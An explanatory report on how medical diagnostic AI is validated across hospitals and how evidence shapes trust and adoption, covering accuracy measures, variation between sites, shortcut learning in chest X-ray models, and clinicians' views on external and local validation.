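# Clinician and patient trust in medical AI, and how evidence from several hospitals affects its adoption

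## What counts as evidence, and what counts as trust?

Diagnostic artificial intelligence (AI) is software that takes in medical data, such as a scan or blood results, and estimates whether a patient has a disease. Developers usually build it by machine learning, which means fitting a statistical model to thousands of past cases with known diagnoses and then using it to score new ones. A tool that does well in the hospital where it was developed may do worse in another with different patients, scanners and staff habits, so researchers ask for tests at several independent hospitals. It is less clear whether passing these tests makes doctors think better of a tool or follow its advice more closely. Patients may not care about the results, and regulators and hospital buyers follow their own rules. Answering these questions requires more precise terms, because "evidence" and "trust" each cover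 several things that people tend to confuse.

### One tool, from developer to bedside

One example of medical AI is software that reads chest X-rays for signs of lung cancer. In England, most patients with symptoms that might point to the disease have a chest X-ray first. In *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, Bramley, Sharman and colleagues (2026) put the number of chest X-rays there at over 8 million a year, most of them normal. Radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical images, struggle to keep up, so a tool that moves suspicious images to the front of the queue is appealing.

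A company builds the model, chooses the training images and finalizes the version it plans to sell. A regulator then decides whether the company may market it. In the United States, the regulator is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which mostly grants *clearance*, or permission based on a device's similarity to one already on the market.

Once a medical AI system is allowed on the market, each hospital or regional health system decides whether to buy it, and also makes a series of smaller decisions that outsiders rarely notice. For example, the Annalise system, which Bramley and colleagues studied at seven National Health Service (NHS) hospital organisations in Greater Manchester, can detect 124 findings on an X-ray. Each site must choose in advance which of these findings should move an image up the queue. In Manchester, a group of chest radiologists, respiratory physicians and radiographers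 chose 32.

Finally, a radiologist, or a radiographer trained to write reports, opens the image and accepts or overrides the output. The patient decides very little. During LungIMPACT, a randomised trial of a different chest X-ray tool at five NHS organisations, notices in the X-ray departments told patients that they could opt out. The trial included 97,731 X-rays, and one person opted out (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, 2026, *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway*). It is not known whether that reflects trust, indifference or an unread notice.

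### Counting right and wrong answers

Two numbers describe how often such a tool is right: its *sensitivity*, the share of people with the disease whom it flags, and its *specificity*, the share of people without the disease whom it clears. Bramley and colleagues estimated both for three settings of the Manchester system, using 13,802 X-rays that general practitioners had requested.

| Findings that trigger a flag | Cancers flagged | Cancers missed | Cancer-free, flagged | Cancer-free, cleared | Sensitivity | Specificity |
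|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 125 | 13 | 1,365 | 12,299 | 90.8% | 90.0% |
| 32 | 132 | 6 | 2,855 | 10,809 | 95.9% | 79.1% |
| 41 | 134 | 4 | 5,100 | 8,564 | 97.3% | 62.7% |

With 32 findings, the tool flags 132 of 138 cancers and clears 10,809 of 13,664 people without cancer. Although these figures are respectable, only 132 of the 2,987 flagged X-rays, or 4.4%, belong to someone with cancer. This share is called the *positive predictive value*, and it depends heavily on how common the disease is. If half of the X-rays came from cancer patients, as in many laboratory tests of radiologists, the same sensitivity and specificity would give a positive predictive value of about 82%.

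The counts are partly modelled. Nobody followed up the 13,802 patients, so the researchers assumed that 1% had a detectable cancer and took the tool's sensitivity from a separate group of 1,282 people with confirmed lung cancer. Everyone in that group had an X-ray on which the original report had noted an abnormality. The 95.9% sensitivity therefore does not measure how well the tool detects cancers that human readers miss.

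Sensitivity rises and specificity falls from the top of the table to the bottom. Many tools produce a score instead of a list of findings, and the user flags everyone who scores above a chosen threshold. Lowering the threshold raises sensitivity and reduces specificity. The receiver operating characteristic curve plots sensitivity against the share of healthy people flagged at every possible threshold. The area under this curve, or *AUROC*, is the probability that the tool scores a randomly chosen sick patient above a randomly chosen healthy one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

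AUROC measures only how well a tool ranks patients by risk. If a tool halved every patient's estimated risk, its AUROC would stay the same, but it would mislead every doctor who took the percentages at face value. *Calibration* is the agreement between estimated risks and observed frequencies. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023) point out in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* that calibration tends to worsen more than ranking does when a model is used in a new place or gets older.

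### The kinds of evidence, in order

The easiest test to run uses the developers' own data. In an *internal test*, they hold back some patients' data, train the model on the rest and then test it on the data they held back. This can catch a model that has merely memorised its training cases, but not one that relies on shortcuts found throughout the dataset. Van Calster and colleagues describe a hip-fracture model that reached an AUROC of 0.78 on held-back X-rays. When researchers compared fractured and unfractured hips from similar patients, imaged on the same kind of scanner and with the same urgency, the figure fell to 0.52, hardly better than chance. Much of the model's performance had apparently come from circumstances such as the type of scanner, and a random split of the same data could not have revealed this.

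*External validation* tests a finished model on patients from a place or time not represented in the data used to build it. Testing on later patients at the same hospital counts, though *Methodological guidance for the evaluation and updating of clinical prediction models*, a systematic review, classes this as a weak form. Testing at one other hospital is stronger because it can reveal that the model depends on local conditions. Van Calster and colleagues still regard a single such study as a snapshot. A good result may mean that the model works well in other hospitals, or only that the second hospital resembles the first. They also suspect that journals requiring "an external validation" encourage researchers to report whichever site gave good results.

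Only *multi-site validation*, which tests a model at several hospitals or clinics, can show how much performance varies between sites, and only if researchers report each site's results separately, because a good average can hide poor results at one hospital. Some studies described as multi-site pool patients from many centres and split them at random into training and test sets. *Preoperative Prediction of Difficult Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy*, a review of tools for gallbladder surgery, notes that this is still an internal test, because every hospital contributed data to the model. Good results at dozens of sites don't guarantee good results at the next one, although Van Calster and colleagues would find them reassuring.

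A hospital can test a model on its own patients, a step called *local validation*, which Van Calster and colleagues recommend before any model goes into use. Getting enough cases is difficult. A common rule of thumb is to include at least 100 to 200 cases in the rarer group. If one X-ray in a hundred shows cancer, the hospital needs 10,000 to 20,000 X-rays with a confirmed outcome for each, which is why the Manchester researchers took their cancer cases from a registry. The results also go out of date as patients, equipment and treatments change.

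All of this can be done with stored data. A *prospective study* runs the tool on patients as they arrive, and *TRIAGE*, a framework for assessing medical AI, distinguishes two types. In a silent or "shadow mode" study, such as the one in Manchester, clinicians do not see the output. Researchers learn whether the tool can handle the real flow of images, at no risk to patients, but not how doctors would use it. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a scoping review, adds that such studies still lack agreed terms and formal guidance. In an interventional study, clinicians see the output, and researchers look for changes in decisions or in patients' health. Without a comparison group, though, the cause of any change is uncertain. Woznitza and colleagues cite a Scottish hospital where the average time to treatment fell from 58 to 51 days after an AI tool was introduced, but the hospital had also gained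 a radiologist and more administrative help.

A *randomised trial* deals with this by assigning the intervention by chance. LungIMPACT randomised the days on which a tool called qXR moved suspicious X-rays up the queue. Across 93,326 X-rays, prioritisation cut the median wait for a report from 47 hours to 34. The median time to a CT scan, the more detailed scan that usually follows, stayed at 53 days. The time to a lung cancer diagnosis was 44 days with prioritisation and 46 without, a difference that chance could easily explain. A test of accuracy, even at many hospitals, could not have shown whether faster reports led to faster diagnosis. Woznitza and colleagues think the hours saved were too few to matter in hospitals with little spare capacity for the next steps.

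The trial compared two ways of using the tool, not AI with no AI, because reporters could see the AI's markings on all days. Five organisations took part, but one supplied 54% of the X-rays. Many trials are far narrower. *The Analytical Framework of Clinical Trials Evaluating Clinical Outcomes* describes an earlier review of 39 randomised trials of AI-assisted tools, 59% of which took place at a single centre. A single-centre trial may prove a benefit in one hospital without showing whether neighbouring hospitals would benefit too, so the steps from internal test to randomised trial are not a simple ranking in which each replaces those below it.

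### Trust, reliance and adoption

*Trust* is an attitude, a person's willingness to depend on a tool, and researchers usually measure it by questionnaire. *Reliance* is behaviour, the extent to which the person's decisions follow the tool's output. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, stress the difference because a user may distrust a system but have to use it, or think highly of it without judging its advice case by case. *Adoption* is an institution's decision to buy a tool and put it into routine use, which can happen without much trust or reliance.

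In LungIMPACT, the hospitals had installed qXR and reporters could see its markings on their screens, but the AI and the final report still disagreed on 30.3% of X-rays. The reporters mostly had reason to disagree, since expert reviewers rejected 28,133 of the AI's positive findings on the disputed X-rays and confirmed 13,975. But 53 of the 558 lung cancers were in patients whose X-ray the AI had marked abnormal and the reporter had called normal. Their median time to diagnosis was 106 days, compared with 38 days when both had marked the X-ray abnormal. Woznitza and colleagues know of only a few definite errors by reporters, so these delays are at most a hint of *under-reliance*, the rejection of correct advice.

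The opposite fault, *over-reliance*, is accepting wrong advice. In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023) had radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays with and without what they believed to be AI output. The researchers had chosen the output by hand and made it wrong in 12 cases. On four X-rays with cancer that the supposed AI called normal, the radiologists missed 2.7% when reading alone and between 21% and 33% when shown the output, depending on how it was presented. The experiment was small, with five readers and four such X-rays, but a study of mammograms with 27 radiologists found a similar effect. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that wrong suggestions in that study cut the share of correct ratings from 82% to 46% even among very experienced readers, and from 80% to 20% among inexperienced ones.

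More trust is therefore not always better. Bernstein's radiologists did better with the supposed AI than without it when it was right, but they trusted it too much when it was wrong. A hospital should want *calibrated trust*, which is high where the tool is accurate and low where it is not. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2020) proposes a way to check for something close to this. Researchers measure people's trust, secretly make the tool worse or better, and measure trust again. If trust does not change, it was based on something other than the tool's performance, perhaps an attractive interface.

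In *Between map and maze*, Piehl, Janssen and colleagues (2026), who found no single definition of trust in 82 papers on healthcare AI, object that calling an amount of trust "appropriate" assumes a universal standard and leaves open who sets it. The objection has merit, because such standards involve choices. The Manchester group chose 32 findings over 41, accepting two more missed cancers to avoid 2,245 false alarms, and patients might have chosen differently. But whether a given X-ray came from someone with cancer is a matter of fact, and trust that stays the same while a tool gets worse is hard to defend by any standard.

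### Two grounds for trusting a tool

A radiologist might trust X-ray software because it outlines a shadow in the lung that looks suspicious to the radiologist too. Or the radiologist might trust it without ever looking at the outline, because it did well in a large independent test. Kelly (2026), in *Extrinsic Trust as a Contractual Framework for Accountable AI in Health Care*, a viewpoint article in a JMIR journal, calls these *intrinsic* and *extrinsic* trust. Intrinsic trust comes from output that makes sense to the clinician, and extrinsic trust comes from evidence that the tool works across different patients and in real conditions. Kelly argues that intrinsic trust gets clinicians to try a tool, while extrinsic trust determines whether a health system deploys it.

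The terms come from Jacovi and colleagues, who treat extrinsic trust as essentially trust in the evaluation. It requires that the tool be good and that the test resemble the cases the user will face. Evidence from several hospitals helps with the second requirement. A small-town doctor can learn little from a result at one distant teaching hospital, but ten varied hospitals probably include one or two like the doctor's own.

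Kelly turns this into a set of promises, each made by a named party. The vendor must show that the tool's stated probabilities match outcomes, that it performs consistently across the patient groups it is meant for, and that its uncertainty rises when the data look unfamiliar. The health system checks the evidence and can suspend the tool if performance slips, and clinicians rely on it within those bounds. This is a proposal, and the claim that extrinsic trust settles adoption has not yet been tested. Kelly's worked example is a single model, built on data from 1,068 patients of one Danish online psychiatric service. *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model* reports interviews with clinicians at a Danish online clinic, who made sense of the output, weighed the risks, and then decided to rely on it under certain conditions. The features that helped them were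 largely intrinsic, such as a display of the reasons for and against each prediction.

Other researchers define intrinsic and extrinsic trust differently. In *Toward Patient-Centered AI Fact Labels*, Yoo, Stroud and colleagues (2025) count a system's accuracy as a source of intrinsic trust and reserve "extrinsic" for outside signals such as a regulator's approval or the maker's reputation. So when a paper reports that people want extrinsic assurance, it may mean they want test results or official approval, depending on how the paper defines the term.

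### Asking people what they would choose

To find out how much weight people give to such things, researchers often use a *choice experiment*, also known as a discrete choice or conjoint experiment. A radiologist might choose between two imaginary X-ray tools. One has a sensitivity of 95%, was tested at one hospital and has a display that explains its output; the other has a sensitivity of 90%, was tested at ten hospitals and has no display. The radiologist then makes a dozen or more such choices, with different combinations of features each time. Because the features vary independently, the researchers can estimate how much each one affects the choice. Suppose that, averaged across the other features, people pick tools with ten test sites 60% of the time and tools with one site 40% of the time. The difference of 20 percentage points is the *average marginal component effect* of the extra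 sites. Participants have to trade one good feature against another, which they don't have to do in a questionnaire that asks whether validation is important. The results are still *stated preferences*, because participants don't pay for the tool, wait for the extra tests or get held responsible for a missed cancer. The experiment also tells them the number of test sites, which they might never have looked up at work.

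## How much does accuracy vary between hospitals?

Testing a tool at ten hospitals is worth more than testing it at one only if its accuracy differs between them, which it usually does. Van Calster and colleagues give three general reasons: patients differ from place to place, measurement procedures differ, and both change over time. For diagnostic tools, these reasons include more specific causes, some of which change how well the tool works, while others change only its measured accuracy.

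### Why the same tool gets different results

Large tumours are easier to see than small ones, so a tool will tend to have higher sensitivity in a hospital that treats mostly advanced disease. Specificity similarly depends on the patients who don't have the disease. Healthy adults at a check-up mostly have clear lungs, while intensive-care patients without pneumonia may have fluid or scarring that looks much like it, so the same software will tend to have lower specificity in intensive care.

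The *prevalence* of a disease, the share of patients who have it, matters even if sensitivity and specificity stay the same. Suppose both are 90%. In a hospital where 10% of patients have the disease, 100 of every 1,000 are sick and 900 are not. The tool correctly flags 90 of the sick and wrongly flags 90 of the others, so its positive predictive value is 90 out of 180, or 50%. In a hospital where the prevalence is 1%, only 10 of every 1,000 patients are sick. The tool flags 9 of them, along with 99 of the 990 who are well, and the positive predictive value falls to 9 out of 108, about 8%. A doctor who moved from the first hospital to the second would find that the flags had gone from being right half the time to being wrong eleven times out of twelve. The general formula is:

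positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) / [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

Real hospitals can differ this much. In *Default-threshold operating-point validation of a commercial chest radiograph AI system*, Basar, Seker and colleagues (2026) tested a product called hChestXR on 940 adults at three hospitals in Turkey and one in Bulgaria. Every patient also had a CT scan within two weeks of the X-ray, which gave the researchers a better standard for judging the tool. They used the manufacturer's default threshold throughout. The table gives the lowest and highest figures among the four hospitals for four of the seven findings the tool looks for.

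| Finding | Prevalence | Sensitivity | Specificity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid around the lungs | 4.3–32.9% | 69–91% | 81–95% | 14–89% |
| Nodule or mass | 4.0–18.8% | 58–83% | 83–94% | 13–69% |
| Consolidation (lung filled with fluid or pus) | 4.7–27.8% | 43–86% | 73–92% | 7–72% |
| Collapsed lung tissue | 1.7–27.6% | 56–68% | 81–100% | 5–100% |

Most of the spread in the last column comes from differences in prevalence. Across all four hospitals, the tool's sensitivity for fluid around the lungs was 84% and its specificity was 87%. If it had matched those figures at every hospital, the positive predictive value would still have ranged from 22% to 76% because of prevalence alone.

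The ranges for sensitivity are uncertain. The 43% for consolidation works out at 6 patients out of 14, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 21% to 67%. Basar and colleagues call the comparisons between hospitals exploratory. Their patients were also sicker than most people who have a chest X-ray, because a doctor had thought a CT scan necessary. In routine use, false alarms would probably make up an even larger share of flags.

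Accuracy also varies because hospitals use different scanners. In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026) tested 22,673 mammograms from six sites of a Swiss screening programme with ProFound AI, a commercial breast cancer tool that scores each mammogram from 0 to 100. They looked for the threshold with the best combination of sensitivity and specificity, first for all the machines combined and then for each make separately.

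| Machine | Sensitivity at common threshold (23) | Specificity at common threshold | Own threshold | Sensitivity at own threshold | Specificity at own threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens | 90.5% | 76.9% | 37 | 87.8% | 87.6% |
| GE | 90.5% | 77.6% | 30 | 90.5% | 83.1% |
| Philips | 65.7% | 95.4% | 16 | 77.1% | 92.0% |

The median score for cancers that the programme had found at screening was 75 on the Siemens machines, 74 on the GE machines and 28 on the Philips machines. A radiologist who reads images from all three could easily dismiss a suspicious shadow because it scored 28, without knowing that this is a typical score for a cancer on a Philips machine. Lowering the Philips threshold to 16 let the tool detect four more cancers, but it still missed 8 of 35.

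Blum and colleagues suspect that the tool was trained on too few Philips images. A company executive told them that the training data came mostly from Siemens, GE and Hologic machines. The study cannot fully separate the effect of the machine from that of the site, because each site used only one make at a time, and 35 cancers is a small number. The researchers also chose each threshold using the same mammograms they used to measure performance, which makes the results on the right-hand side of the table look better than they would on new mammograms. Even so, the tool's licence covered all three makes, and the screening programme had not known that the scores differed.

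Measured accuracy also depends on how researchers decide who has the disease. A CT scan can reveal a nodule too small to see on an X-ray. Basar and colleagues counted a finding only if their radiologists agreed that it was also visible on the X-ray. They cite a study of a different product whose measured performance was lower when every abnormality on CT counted. Two hospitals with different labelling rules could therefore report different accuracy for the same tool on the same images.

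### A model that could recognise hospitals

All of this would affect even a tool that looked only at signs of disease. But a machine-learning model can also take shortcuts, as the hip-fracture model apparently did. If one hospital has far more sick patients than another, anything that identifies the hospital, even a mark in the corner of the image, will help the model predict which patients are sick.

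Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, investigated this with 158,323 chest X-rays from three American sources: the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a patient-care network in Indiana. They used deep learning, a form of machine learning built on many-layered neural networks, to train models to find signs of pneumonia. One model learned from NIH images, another from Mount Sinai images and a third from both. The researchers then tested each model on patients it had not seen, with these AUROCs:

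| Trained on | NIH | Mount Sinai | NIH and Mount Sinai pooled | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The first two models, each trained on one hospital, did worse at the other hospital. Oddly, the model trained on both (bottom row) scored 0.931 on the pooled test but only 0.733 and 0.805 at the two hospitals separately.

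A model's AUROC can be higher on the pooled data than at either hospital because the two hospitals have very different pneumonia rates. AUROC reflects how often a model ranks a sick patient above a healthy one. In the pooled data, most such pairs consist of a sick patient from Mount Sinai, where 34.2% of X-rays counted as pneumonia, and a healthy patient from the NIH, where only 1.2% did. A model can rank these pairs correctly just by identifying which hospital each image came from. Zech and colleagues found that ranking patients by hospital alone, without using the images, gave an AUROC of 0.861.

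A separate model trained to recognise the hospital correctly identified the source of 99.95% of the NIH images and 99.98% of the Mount Sinai ones. It used the metal tokens that technicians place in the image to mark left and right, but cropping them out would not have stopped it from recognising the hospital. When the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, on average about 36 of them were each enough to identify the source with at least 95% certainty.

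To test whether the pneumonia models exploited such clues, Zech and colleagues built training sets with 10,000 patients from each of the two hospitals. They kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5% but varied how the cases were divided between the hospitals. When the rate was 5% at each hospital, the model's AUROC was 0.739 on new patients from the same two hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the AUROC rose to 0.899 at the original hospitals and fell to 0.641 in Indiana. This is strong evidence that the model used a shortcut, because the researchers had set out to change only the disease rates at the two hospitals.

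The actual pneumonia rates differed because the patients and the labeling rules differed. Most of the Mount Sinai images came from portable scanners, which staff use for inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, while all the Indiana images came from outpatients. Mount Sinai images also counted as positive if the radiologist's report mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, a looser rule than at the other two sites.

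The AUROC fell from 0.931 in the pooled test to 0.815 in Indiana mainly because the pooled test had produced an inflated score. Adding the second hospital to the training data doesn't seem to have hurt, since the model trained on both hospitals did at least as well in Indiana as the models trained on one. A buyer who relied on the pooled test would still have expected too much. With thresholds set to catch at least 95% of pneumonia cases, the model cleared 71% of the patients without pneumonia in the pooled test but only 23% in Indiana. The Indiana data contained just 39 cases, so the AUROC there could plausibly lie between 0.745 and 0.885.

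These were research models from 2018, trained on data from one or two hospitals. Commercial developers can use much more varied data, which should make crude shortcuts less useful, but it does not make a tool safe everywhere. ProFound AI, which did so poorly on the Philips machines, was trained on about 6 million images from more than 100 sites.

### How large is the usual drop?

*External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis* (Yu, Mohajer and Eng, 2022) reviewed 83 studies, published between January 2015 and April 2021, that had tested deep learning algorithms on external data. Of the 86 algorithms in these studies, 70 (81%) did worse on the external data than on the developers' own. On a scale from 0 to 1, performance fell by at least 0.05 for 42 algorithms (49%) and by at least 0.10 for 21 (24%). A fall in AUROC from 0.90 to 0.80 is a drop of 0.10. The reviewers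 looked for study features associated with larger drops and found none.

These percentages are a rough guide. The studies covered different diseases and used different measures of performance, so Yu and colleagues could not combine them into one average. The external datasets were often small, so chance must have produced some of the drops and gains. Publication bias may also have affected the percentages, since developers have little reason to report that their tool failed elsewhere. *Radiology artificial intelligence*, a 2022 review of work from 2015 to 2019, found a similar pattern in 77 studies. Performance fell by 6% on average, but individual results ranged from a 4% gain to a 44% loss.

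More recent reviews suggest that the size of the drop depends on the task. *Deep learning for detecting early gastric cancer with white-light endoscopy*, a 2026 meta-analysis, reports that software for detecting early stomach cancer in endoscopy images had an AUROC of 0.97 in internal tests and 0.89 in external ones. Sensitivity fell from 91% to 82% and specificity from 93% to 83%. Only four studies supplied the external figures, and they showed signs of publication bias.

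Software that detects age-related macular degeneration, an eye disease, from photographs of the retina seems to do better. In *Performance and Clinical Utility of Deep Learning*, another 2026 meta-analysis, sensitivity was 91% in the nine studies with external validation and 90% in the five without. Specificity was 94% and 91%, respectively. This is encouraging, but the two groups of studies tested different tools, so the comparison doesn't show that any one tool kept its accuracy when it moved to a new site.

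Some reported drops also combine the effect of changing hospitals with the effect of testing on new patients. Chen, Feucht and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Head and Neck Surgical Oncology*, describe a model for finding hidden spread of cancer to the lymph nodes, with an AUROC of 0.92 in the training group and 0.72 in an external one. They attribute gaps like this to varied data, imaging protocols and local labelling habits. That may be right, but a model can partly memorise the patients it was trained on, so some of the difference might have appeared with new patients at the same hospital. To estimate the effect of changing hospitals fairly, a study needs to compare its external results with results from held-back patients at the original site. Studies that report both are still scarce in radiology. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*,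 a 2025 review with strict entry criteria, found only six from 2022 onwards, all of which used stored data.

### What can the next hospital expect?

A hospital considering buying a tool wants to know how well it will perform there, which the average across other hospitals does not measure. The usual way of reporting that average can make it look like a much better forecast of local performance than it is.

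Suppose that researchers test a tool at many hospitals and find a mean AUROC of 0.85. The *standard error* of the mean, which measures how uncertain the average is, is 0.01. The *between-site standard deviation*, which measures how much the true AUROC varies from one hospital to another, is 0.04. A 95% confidence interval for the mean uses only the first of these:

0.85 ± 1.96 × 0.01, or 0.83 to 0.87

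A 95% *prediction interval*, which gives the likely range for one new hospital, has to include both sources of uncertainty:

mean ± 1.96 × √(standard error² + between-site standard deviation²)

= 0.85 ± 1.96 × √(0.01² + 0.04²), or about 0.77 to 0.93

The tool's average AUROC is thus almost certainly above 0.82, but a particular hospital might still get 0.77. Testing at more hospitals would shrink the standard error, but it wouldn't reduce the differences between hospitals. Even if the average were known exactly, the prediction interval would still run from about 0.77 to 0.93.

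Testing at very few hospitals widens the interval further, because the between-site standard deviation is then only a very rough estimate. Statisticians commonly allow for this by replacing 1.96 with a larger number from the t distribution. With five hospitals, that number is about 3.18, the standard error would be at least 0.018, and the interval would run from 0.71 to 0.99. Many "multi-site" studies have no more than five sites, although some researchers test more widely. *Advances in the Interpretation of the Electrocardiogram by Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 review, mentions electrocardiogram models that their developers tested on as many as 10 or 11 external datasets.

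The formula assumes that results across sites follow a roughly bell-shaped distribution and that the new hospital resembles those in the study, but either assumption can fail. Results in the Swiss mammography study fell into two clusters, and if all the test sites had used Siemens and GE machines, no interval calculated from their results would have shown that accuracy might differ at a hospital with a Philips machine.

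Published prediction intervals can be very wide. *Diagnostic Performance of Machine Learning for Systemic Lupus Erythematosus*, a 2026 meta-analysis of tools for diagnosing lupus, an autoimmune disease, found a pooled sensitivity of 90% in nine studies with independent external validation. The confidence interval was 77% to 96%, but the prediction interval was 32% to 99%, so a tool in a new study could detect nearly every patient with lupus or miss two-thirds of them. The pooled figure is therefore a poor guide to the result of a new study, although the range overstates how much a single product would vary between hospitals because the nine studies tested different models. *AI-Based Sepsis Prediction in Hospitalized Adults*, a 2026 review of tools that predict a life-threatening reaction to infection, also emphasizes prediction intervals over a single pooled AUROC.

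Variation between hospitals can also be small. In *Stage-driven mortality and clinical risk stratification among lung cancer patients* (2026), researchers in Dhaka used a simple statistical method to predict death in people already diagnosed with lung cancer. They fitted the model on three hospitals, tested it on the fourth and repeated this until each of the four had served as the test site. The AUROC was 0.769 on the patients used to build the model and 0.753 across the left-out hospitals. Because of its task and method, the model is only loosely comparable with software that reads images. The same procedure would suit diagnostic tools well, since it tests the model at each hospital without using that hospital's data to build it.

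### Should local testing replace external validation?

If good results at other hospitals can't guarantee good results locally, perhaps hospitals should stop asking how a model performs elsewhere. *The myth of generalisability in clinical research and machine learning* (Futoma, Simons and colleagues, 2020) takes roughly this position. It argues that a narrow focus on whether a model works everywhere can lead people to overlook models that would be useful in particular settings, and that the goal should be usefulness in patient care.

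In *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation*, Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023) point out that researchers often choose external datasets because they are available, whether or not they resemble the hospitals that will use the tool. Passing such a test is weak evidence that a model will work at a hospital with different patients and routines, and no evidence that it will still work next year. They propose that each hospital test a model on its own past records, then run it on current patients without showing clinicians the output, adjust it with the data collected and keep repeating the tests for as long as the model is in use. Software companies already monitor and update their models this way. They also note that the developer of a widely used sepsis model moved towards adjusting it for each hospital after criticism of its local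 performance.

Their case is strongest for models that use information about how a hospital runs. A model that predicts which patients will return after discharge depends on local care practices, and Youssef and colleagues say they would be suspicious if one worked equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai. A year earlier, in Stanford HAI's *Healthcare Algorithms Don’t Always Need to Be Generalizable* (2022), co-author Nigam Shah said that models based on biology alone should work the same way for everyone, but that for others it would be better to share recipes for building useful local models.

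The pneumonia study suggests that that line is hard to draw even for an X-ray tool, which seems to belong on the biological side. An X-ray shows a patient's lungs, but it also reflects the scanner, the technician's habits and the ward, and a model can use all of this information.

Local tests alone can miss a model's reliance on one hospital's equipment. At Mount Sinai, Zech and colleagues found that a model could tell inpatient from emergency-department X-rays with 100% accuracy. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and pneumonia was more common among the inpatients (41.1% against 32.8%). A pneumonia model that had learned to recognise the scanner would do well in a test at Mount Sinai, silent or otherwise, but might fail when the hospital replaced its machines. Adjusting the model with local data could even strengthen its reliance on the scanner. The sepsis review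 similarly notes that strong results on a hospital's own data may reflect dependence on patterns peculiar to that site. A test at a hospital with different scanners could reveal the failure before it affected patients, whereas repeated local tests would reveal it only afterwards.

Another objection to local testing is that small hospitals lack the data and staff for it. If 1% of chest X-rays show the disease, a hospital that takes 5,000 a year would need two to four years to collect the 100 to 200 positive X-rays that the usual rule of thumb requires, and by then it may have a new scanner or a new version of the software. Someone also has to determine what each scan shows. In the Turkish and Bulgarian study, each hospital needed a thoracic radiologist with at least five years' experience and a trainee to review the scans. One hospital still had no cases of collapsed lung (pneumothorax) and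 another had none of fluid in the lungs (pulmonary oedema), so neither could measure the tool's sensitivity for the condition it lacked.

Youssef and colleagues reply in part that even small amounts of local data can be valuable for adjusting a model. They may be right, but adjusting a model takes less evidence than showing that it is safe. The burden would also fall unevenly, because hospitals in data-poor regions have the most reason to doubt results from elsewhere and are probably the least able to produce their own. Mitchell, Dee and Celi, in *Generalisability through local validation*, warn that continuing to leave these regions out of medical AI research may perpetuate global health inequity.

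Other researchers want both local testing and external validation. *Bridging the Artificial Intelligence Translation Gap in Perioperative Pulmonary and Respiratory Complications* (2026) proposes choosing the test according to where the model will be used. A hospital that builds a model for its own use can begin with local and silent testing, while external validation becomes particularly important for a model meant for use elsewhere. *From bedside to bench* (2026) calls external validation essential for any tool intended for use beyond the place where it was developed, but adds that validation is never finished because populations and care keep changing. The second paper's position seems better for commercial diagnostic tools, since nearly all of them are meant for use outside the place where they were developed.

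Hospitals can also combine the two kinds of evidence, which helps small hospitals most. The tool in the earlier example had a mean AUROC of 0.85 and a prediction interval of 0.77 to 0.93. Suppose a small hospital tests it on about 30 confirmed cases and gets 0.75, with a standard error of 0.05. On its own, this result is compatible with anything from 0.65 to 0.85. Weighting the local result and the result from elsewhere by their precision gives a combined estimate of 0.81, with a range of about 0.75 to 0.87. The tool is probably somewhat less accurate at this hospital than average, which neither source would have shown as clearly alone. The calculation requires the between-site standard deviation, which is one more reason to report results hospital by hospital, as *TRIAGE* recommends.

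## What evidence do clinicians ask for?

A tool's accuracy can change from one hospital to the next, so clinicians have good reason to ask where else researchers have tested it. In interviews and surveys, they regularly say that a tool must be validated before they will use it, and a few specifically mention tests in other hospitals. Clinicians seldom say how many hospitals would be enough, and many put more weight on a national guideline, a randomised trial or results from their own patients.

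### Tests elsewhere and tests at home

The most direct praise for external validation comes from users of the VOCAL-Penn score, a tool much simpler than most medical AI. It is a free online calculator for patients with cirrhosis (severe scarring of the liver) who may need surgery. A doctor enters nine items, including routine blood results, and the calculator estimates the patient's risk of dying or having serious liver complications after the operation. Its developers used records from the US Veterans Affairs (VA) health system, which treats military veterans, and researchers also tested the score in other health systems. Khan, Bolas and Mahmud interviewed 22 clinicians about it for *Five essential features for adoption of clinical risk prediction tools* (2025). One said the external validation "made me more confident" in using the score. Another trusted it because it was more accurate than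 an older calculator from the Mayo Clinic.

One interviewee also wanted validation with more women, because VA patients are mostly men. This is more useful than a general call for more testing, because testing at more hospitals with mostly male patients would not meet it. But much of what the interviewees wanted had little to do with evidence. They liked calculators that they could find with a quick web search and complete in under a minute. Khan and colleagues therefore list efficiency and accessibility alongside transparency, accuracy and generalisability as the features that matter for adoption. The interviews don't show whether anyone would give up a well-validated score because it took five minutes.

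These clinicians were probably inclined to view the score favorably. Eighteen of the 22 already knew it, nine used it regularly, and the interviewers came from the University of Pennsylvania, which the score is named after.

Cardiologists in the Netherlands gave similar answers about ARGUS, a tool that was still in development. It uses routine health records to identify patients with chest complaints who probably do not have coronary artery disease (a narrowing of the arteries that supply the heart) and could therefore skip a scan. *Ethically aligning a cardiovascular AI-DSS to exclude coronary artery disease* (Drogt, Jongsma and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews from 2020 and 2021 with 11 cardiologists, two of them still in training, and 20 patients. Ten of the cardiologists and 14 of the patients named validity as a condition for trusting the tool's output.

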